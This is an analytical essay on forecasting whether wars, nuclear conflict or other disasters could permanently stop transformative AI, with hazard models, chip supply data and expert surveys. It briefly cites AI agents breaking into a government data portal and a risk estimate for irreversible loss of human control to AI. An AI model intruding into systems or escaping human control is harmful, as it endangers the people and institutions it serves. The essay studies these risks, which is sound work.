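The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these risks. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said a separate dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

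Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the goals of the talks. He wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and expects them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set minimum safety rules, but it is a weak source for such an important claim.

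The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes a case where a hotline might help. If AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Whether a hotline helped would depend on who answered it and what counted as an incident. The newspaper also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

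A hotline addresses accidents and misunderstandings, but it would do little to stop a government that had correctly understood its rival's progress and decided to attack. Whether China thinks it is being shut out matters more for that danger. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

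In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the same statement in 1985. Russia and the other four main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so it does not rule out a conventional war. The talks probably lower the risk of war a little, mostly by making an accident easier to explain.

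### What forecasters say about war

The 2021 forecast of a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan covered five years, which have almost passed without one. The forecasters thought this outcome more likely, so it is little evidence for or against their figure. At the same yearly rate of about 3%, the chance of a conflict over the next six years would be about one in six.

Surveys of strategists sound more alarming. In the Atlantic Council's survey, published in early 2025, about 65% of respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. Over the same period, about 40% expected a world war and 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon. These figures are the shares of respondents who expected each event, not estimates of its probability. If every respondent thought an invasion was 55% likely, all of them might agree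 that it would happen.

Probability estimates for a large nuclear war are much lower. In an October 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. That is about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions. The clock is symbolic and doesn't correspond to any probability.

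None of these forecasts isolates the effect of AI. If AI raised nuclear risk by half from the experts' estimate, it would add about 0.13 percentage points a year, or 0.8 over six years. If it raised the risk of a deadly conflict over Taiwan by half, it would add about 1.5 points a year. Forecasters should therefore worry mainly about Taiwan if they care about delay, and about nuclear war if they care about a permanent stop.

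### How much AI still depends on Taiwan

Chip production has been spreading slowly since 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor chips in 2022, down from 92% in 2019, and that South Korea had the rest. They projected that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032. Most of the planned increase outside Taiwan is in the United States.

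AI depends on Taiwan more than the 69% suggests, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely mainly on TSMC to make their AI chips, and Samsung's South Korean factories make few of them. TSMC's first Arizona plant began large-scale production in late 2024, more than four years after the company announced it, and made its first wafers for Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2025. The plant's output was only a small part of TSMC's total, so Taiwan probably still makes close to 90% of the leading AI chips.

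An AI chip also has to be joined to fast memory in a step called advanced packaging, and in 2025 the wafers from Arizona still went to Taiwan for it. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona as part of a $165 billion investment. It introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first, and began mass production of its 2-nanometre chips there in late 2025, while it was making an older generation in Arizona.

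TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once all its planned factories there are running. A war that closed Taiwan's plants might remove about nine-tenths of the supply of leading AI chips today, and about seven-tenths after the expansion. Both losses would be severe, but the second would leave about three times as large a share of the supply. The engineers in Arizona could also train others, although they might struggle to develop new processes without the research staff in Taiwan.

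A war confined to Taiwan would therefore delay transformative AI by years and leave other countries able to rebuild. A nuclear war that also destroyed factories in the United States, South Korea and Europe would be much more dangerous, because it could remove the equipment, skills and customers at the same time. Such a war is by far the least likely of those considered here, but it is still the most likely way for a war to stop AI development permanently.

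### Could a war speed AI up?

Wars often speed up technology. The Second World War brought radar, mass-produced penicillin, early electronic computers and, about three years after the Manhattan Project began, the atomic bomb. A government at war over AI, or close to war, would probably spend far more on AI and set aside rules that slow its development. Rivalry without fighting can also speed up technology, as it did in the space race.

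The United States built the atomic bomb in factories that no enemy could reach. Countries whose industry came under attack had less success with new weapons. Germany flew jet fighters in 1944, but Allied bombing of its fuel plants kept many of them on the ground. An AI programme without chips would be in a similar position, because few factories can make chips and extra money can't quickly buy more of them.

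The best example of a country quickly replacing a vital supply lost in war is American synthetic rubber. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. The United States had made only a few thousand tons of synthetic rubber the year before, but by 1945 it was making more than 800,000 tons a year. Advanced chips would be harder to replace. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American oil and tyre companies could build the plants. An advanced chip factory needs lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes, and TSMC's Arizona plant took more than four years even in peacetime.

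The effect on AI would depend most on where the war happened. A war in Europe or the Middle East that left Taiwan alone might well speed AI up. A war over Taiwan would slow it for at least several years, although governments would build chip factories as fast as they could and researchers would learn to do more with the chips they already had. If the survivors then raced each other again, the delay might be shorter than one would expect from the destruction.

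## How to forecast when AI progress drives both outcomes

A stopping catastrophe affects a forecast of transformative AI only if it happens first, so a forecaster has to compare two hazards. Let a be the yearly hazard of transformative AI and c the yearly hazard of a stopping catastrophe. In the simplest model, both hazards are constant and neither depends on the other. Nobody has measured either one, so the values of a and c in the examples are illustrative.

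### Constant and independent hazards

The chance that neither event has happened by year t is e^(−(a + c)t). For the catastrophe to come first at about time t, neither event can have happened before then, and the catastrophe has to happen in the next short interval dt. The chance of that is c × e^(−(a + c)t) × dt. Adding it up over all future time gives

share of futures stopped = c / (a + c).

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year (a) and a catastrophe that would prevent it has a 0.1% chance each year (c), the catastrophe comes first in 1.0% of futures. Raising c to 0.5% raises that share to 4.8%. If c is 0.5% and a is only 2%, the share is 20%, because the average wait for transformative AI is fifty years instead of ten. When c is much smaller than a, the share is roughly c multiplied by the average wait.

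The same model gives the chance that transformative AI has arrived by year t:

F(t) = a / (a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)t)).

With a = 2% and c = 0.5%, the chance of arrival within ten years is 17.7%, compared with 18.1% if stopping catastrophes were impossible. Within 75 years it is 68% instead of 78%, and it never exceeds 80%, however long the period. Stopping catastrophes therefore barely affect a forecast for the next decade, even at a fairly high value of c, but they matter much more when forecasting whether transformative AI will ever arrive.

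### Danger that rises with capability

A constant c understates the risk if AI systems become more dangerous as they improve. Suppose transformative AI takes exactly ten years to arrive. If c stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of a stopping catastrophe is 1.0%. If c grows at a steady percentage rate from 0.1% to 1% over the ten years, the chance is 3.8%, almost four times as high.

But better AI also brings transformative AI closer, so its hazard a may rise too. If the first event comes at time t, the chance that it is the catastrophe is c(t) / (a(t) + c(t)). The share of futures in which a catastrophe stops transformative AI is the average of this ratio, weighted by how likely the first event is to come at each time. If AI progress triples both hazards, the first event comes sooner, but the share doesn't change. The share rises only if c grows by a larger factor than a.

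The estimates for human-caused epidemics rise by a factor of about two to seven if AI reaches certain capabilities. On Metaculus, the expected wait for transformative AI fell from nineteen years to six between 2022 and 2026, which roughly triples a. The share of futures stopped would therefore rise if the danger grew sevenfold, but fall if it only doubled. This comparison is crude because the two changes cover different periods, but it shows that growing danger doesn't necessarily make a stop more likely.

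### Fast worlds and slow worlds

Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so a forecaster should also consider how the danger varies with that speed. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, a is 20% and c is 0.5%. If it is slow, a is 2% and c is 0.1%. The table gives the share of futures in which a catastrophe stops transformative AI, for every combination of these hazards. It includes the two combinations that the assumption rules out, which pair a hazard from fast progress with one from slow progress.

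| | c = 0.5% | c = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| a = 20% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| a = 2% | 20% | 4.8% |

The share is 2.4% in the fast world and 4.8% in the slow world, for an average of 3.6%. A forecaster with the same uncertainty about each hazard who treated the hazards as independent would average all four cells and get 6.9%. Most of the difference comes from the bottom left cell, where AI is as dangerous as in the fast world but transformative AI takes fifty years on average. That world is unlikely if danger comes from progress.

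The link between AI progress and danger can lower a forecast as well as raise it, because danger tends to be high when the wait for transformative AI is short and low when it is long. Averaging the hazards before applying the formula would also be wrong. The averages, a = 11% and c = 0.3%, give 2.7%, which is too low because it doesn't account for the long wait in the slow world.

In this example the slow world is riskier, because its yearly danger is a fifth as high but the wait is ten times as long. The two worlds would be equally risky if c in the fast world were 1%, and above that the fast world would be riskier.

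Dangers that don't depend on AI raise the share more in the slow world than in the fast one. If they add 0.2 percentage points to c in both worlds, the share rises from 2.4% to 3.4% in the fast world and from 4.8% to 13% in the slow one.

### AI that becomes dangerous and then stalls

The worst case is that AI becomes dangerous and then stops improving before it becomes transformative. If the yearly chance of catastrophe, c, is 0.5%, catastrophe stops transformative AI in 20% of futures when the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving, a, falls to 2%, and in 50% when a falls to 0.5%. If a falls to zero and the danger never goes away, a catastrophe is eventually certain, although the chance of one within 75 years is still only 31%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also makes catastrophe certain unless the hazard falls towards zero, but they add that the hazard may be extremely low if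 technology stops at an early level. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far AI gets before it stalls.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a stall in AI progress among four classes of scenario that the OECD considers plausible by 2030. In that scenario, AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. The possible causes are diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a large fall in investment and a lack of new algorithms. Progress continued through 2026, so a stall that began now would leave the world with more capable AI than one that began in 2025.

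A commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to treating the hazard as constant after a halt. He expected it to fall close to zero and stay there if nobody is inventing new dangerous technologies. This is partly right, because defenders would have time to repair software, stockpile vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. If c started at 0.5% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 7%. But people might keep finding new harmful uses for existing models, so the danger might well rise for some years before it fell.

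Governments could also cause a stall on purpose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries. The pause removes the danger of training stronger systems, while the danger from existing systems continues but shrinks as safety research advances. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could match the most advanced existing systems. In Gan's example, where one country starts six months behind, both would voluntarily keep to the agreement for only about nineteen months. At c = 0.5%, a pause of that length adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk. A pause of several decades would add much more risk, but it would need much better monitoring than the example assumes.

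### Does speed reduce exposure?

The effect of faster progress depends on whether danger comes from the level AI has reached or from the speed of change. Write A for the level of technology, c(A) for the hazard at that level and v(A) for the speed at which the world moves through it. The total exposure is

X = ∫ c(A) / v(A) dA,

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the exposure over all future technology because they study the survival of civilisation. For a stopping catastrophe, the sum ends at the level where AI becomes transformative.

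As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, doubling the speed at every level halves the exposure X, unless the hazard rises with speed. They let the hazard grow in proportion to v^ζ, where v is the speed and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard depends on it. Doubling the speed then multiplies X by 2^(ζ − 1). The table applies this to a world that would otherwise spend ten years at a hazard of 0.5%.

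| Case | Yearly hazard | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% |
| Double speed, danger depends only on level (ζ = 0) | 0.5% | 5 | 2.5% |
| Double speed, danger proportional to speed (ζ = 1) | 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Double speed, danger proportional to speed squared (ζ = 2) | 2% | 5 | 9.5% |

The risk from a chatbot that helps people make a pathogen is closer to ζ = 0, because it continues each year that people can use the chatbot without good defences in place. The risk from a rival government's fear of being overtaken may well have a ζ above 1, because a sudden leap is more alarming than a gradual advance and leaves less time for talks. The LEAP panellists' written reasons also suggest a ζ above zero. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves governments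 and society less time to adapt.

Sensible policy makes speed less dangerous. If governments choose the best trade-off between safety and consumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1),

once governments have begun to restrict risky activity. Here β measures how sharply the hazard falls when they do so, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. With both at 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1.

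This result partly depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which covers every biological experiment under way. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own. The result also requires governments to respond well, which rivalry may prevent.

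Several models of how fast to develop AI, all from 2026, combine the two kinds of danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the total hazard as

H = ∫ [h(F) / f(F) + k(F)] × e^(−S) dF,

where F is AI capability, f is the speed of progress, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress increases only the first term, but it also gives S more time to grow. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that whether delay helps depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

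In the baseline example, development at full speed takes eighteen months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, half from each kind of hazard. If going slower produced no extra safety knowledge, halving the speed would raise the chance to 87.5%. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later hazard by almost two-thirds. On that assumption, if a common rule slowed all the companies so that development took 69 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The difference depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, as Gan acknowledges in the related paper on risk ceilings.

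Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It covers irreversible loss of human control between the time AI automates software engineering and the time it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of that climb in capability, which takes only about the last three months at full speed, so most of it would come when AI was already transformative or nearly so. The 75% is therefore not a value for c, because a forecaster who used it that way would mainly be counting takeovers by transformative AI as reasons why transformative AI never arrived. The equation is still useful for earlier dangers if vaccines, repaired software and military hotlines take the place of safety knowledge.

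### The chance that a disaster is permanent

A forecaster can't observe c directly, but can split it into two factors, c = d × p, where d is the yearly hazard of a severe disaster and p is the chance that such a disaster ends AI development for good. The table gives the share of futures stopped when d is 1% a year.

| Chance that a disaster is permanent | Share stopped if a = 10% | Share stopped if a = 2% |
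|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 33% |

While p is small, the share rises almost in proportion to it. If one person thinks 1 in 100 severe disasters would be permanent and another thinks 1 in 2 would be, their estimates of the share will differ by a factor of about 40 or 50, even if they agree about everything else.

Different disasters need different values of p. Suppose crippling cyberattacks happen at 2% a year and one in a thousand is permanent, while nuclear wars that kill more than ten million people happen at 0.25% a year and one in twenty is permanent. Nuclear war is then eight times rarer but adds about six times as much to c.

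Disasters that don't stop AI permanently still matter, because they lengthen the wait for transformative AI. Suppose d is 1%, p is 10%, and each severe disaster that isn't permanent halts AI development for twenty years, during which c stays at 0.1%. Including these halts raises the share of futures in which transformative AI is stopped from 1.0% to 1.2% if a is 10%, and from 4.8% to 5.6% if a is 2%.

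### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth LEAP survey comes closest to estimating the danger separately for slow and rapid AI progress. Panellists gave one set of forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity if progress is slow, with AI in 2030 only a capable assistant to human workers. They gave another if progress is rapid and AI has matched the best people by then. The table compares the median expert's answers with those from the institute's 2022 tournament, which asked a similar question without specifying how fast AI would progress.

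| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In the slow case the hazard is about 0.02% a year until 2030 and 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050. In the rapid case it is about 0.2% a year in both periods. These rates are rough because they come from subtracting medians.

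The 2030 figures are the most relevant to a stopping catastrophe because AI is already transformative by then in the rapid scenario, so most of the later risk comes too late to prevent it. The 1% risk by 2030 is therefore close to an upper limit on the chance that a disaster of this size prevents transformative AI in that scenario. In the slow scenario the wait is longer, and the limit is about 1% if transformative AI arrives around 2050.

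If one such disaster in ten were permanent, a catastrophe would prevent transformative AI in at most about 0.1% of futures, whether progress is rapid or slow. Rapid progress makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer years before transformative AI arrives, and on these forecasts the two effects roughly cancel. A forecaster who combined the rapid scenario's danger with the slow scenario's wait would use the 5% for 2050 and get 0.5%, which is five times too high.

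The limit applies only to AI-related disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Smaller disasters that led to a lasting worldwide ban would add to it, as would disasters unrelated to AI. In the rapid case, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, reports that participants also answered a few conditional questions afterwards. The superforecasters who replied had given a median chance of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and this rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

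The follow-up question defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something comparably profound. A separate question used "transformative AI" to mean a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. This definition is more precise than Karnofsky's and probably harder to meet, since a great transition could begin with slower growth. Under it, the superforecasters again gave 1% by 2100, and the experts gave 3%.

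The superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Multiplying this by the 1% accounts for 0.13 of the 0.225 percentage points, so more than half of their extinction risk came from the 13% of cases in which AGI arrives by then. This is a rough calculation because it uses medians and because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction. Still, it suggests that these forecasters already expected more danger if AI progressed faster. Their low overall figure partly reflected an expectation of slow progress, and some of them would presumably have raised it if they had known how AI would advance by 2026.

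These conditional forecasts assume that AGI has arrived and mostly cover what might happen afterwards, so they don't measure the chance of a stopping catastrophe. Estimating that requires the chance of a disaster while transformative AI has not yet arrived, which the tournament's questions didn't cover.

### How far to trust small probabilities

People are poor judges of very small probabilities, and they get no quick feedback to correct them. A forecaster who thinks an event is extremely unlikely might write 0.1% or 0.001%, and either could seem reasonable. Because the share of futures stopped is almost proportional to c, that hundredfold difference would change the share almost a hundredfold.

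The tournament tried to reward accuracy with reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned more if they correctly predicted what others would forecast. Those who did best at this were less worried about AI. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median probability of 0.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, a tenth of the median for all thirty. But five people is a very small sample, and Hadshar says there isn't enough evidence that people who predict others' answers well also make accurate forecasts over decades. The method might favour people who know what a group usually thinks.

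Discussion doesn't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much after long discussion.

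Forecasts of a catastrophe from any cause differ less, but still by a factor of about four. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance by 2100, about 0.12% a year. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports an older Metaculus median of 33% for the human population falling by at least 10% within five years during this century, about 0.5% a year. These rates are close to the 0.1% and 0.5% used for c in the examples above, but c should include only disasters that end AI development for good. If one catastrophe in ten did that, c would be about 0.01% to 0.05%, and with a = 10% a catastrophe would end AI development in 0.1% to 0.5% of futures. The values in the examples are therefore probably too high, unless much smaller disasters could also lead to permanent bans.

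Estimates of *a* have weaknesses too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording of expert surveys affects the answers, respondents may not be typical, and an initial number can influence later judgments. It is also unclear whether experts' dates have moved closer because of real progress, or because forecasters have always tended to place AGI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead. LEAP reduces some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly, which shows who changes their mind and when. Despite these weaknesses, plausible values of *a* differ by a factor of perhaps ten, while plausible values of *c* differ by a factor of hundreds.

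### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster should first write down a few scenarios for AI progress and give each a probability. One scenario should be a stall, because a small chance of a stall can account for most of the risk. Forecasters should check what published weights measure before using them as probabilities. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the LEAP panel, a critic questioned whether the weights of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress were probabilities. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent who was certain that 30% of them would choose slow progress should have answered 30%, however likely slow progress was.

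The next step is to estimate a, d and p within each scenario, based on conditions in that world rather than today's. The forecaster should calculate the share of futures stopped in each scenario before averaging the results. The table does this with invented values, assuming that one severe disaster in ten is permanent.

| Scenario | Probability | a | d | Share stopped | Contribution to the total |
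|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.15 points |
| Steady | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.50 points |
| Stall | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.1% | 1.82 points |

The total chance that a catastrophe prevents transformative AI for good is about 2.5%. Almost three-quarters of that comes from the stall, although the forecaster gives that scenario a one-in-five chance. The total falls to 0.3% if one disaster in a hundred is permanent, and rises to about 10% if half are. In the original case, stopping catastrophes lower the chance of transformative AI within 24 years only from 67.0% to 66.6%. The forecaster should therefore publish the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date separately from the chance that a catastrophe prevents it for good.

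It also helps to decide in advance which events would change the estimates. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a way of finding questions about earlier events whose answers would shift a later forecast. A laboratory trial in which AI helped many novices succeed would raise d in every scenario. Two years without better models would raise the probability of a stall. After a severe disaster, how quickly companies and governments resumed AI development would be the first direct evidence about p.
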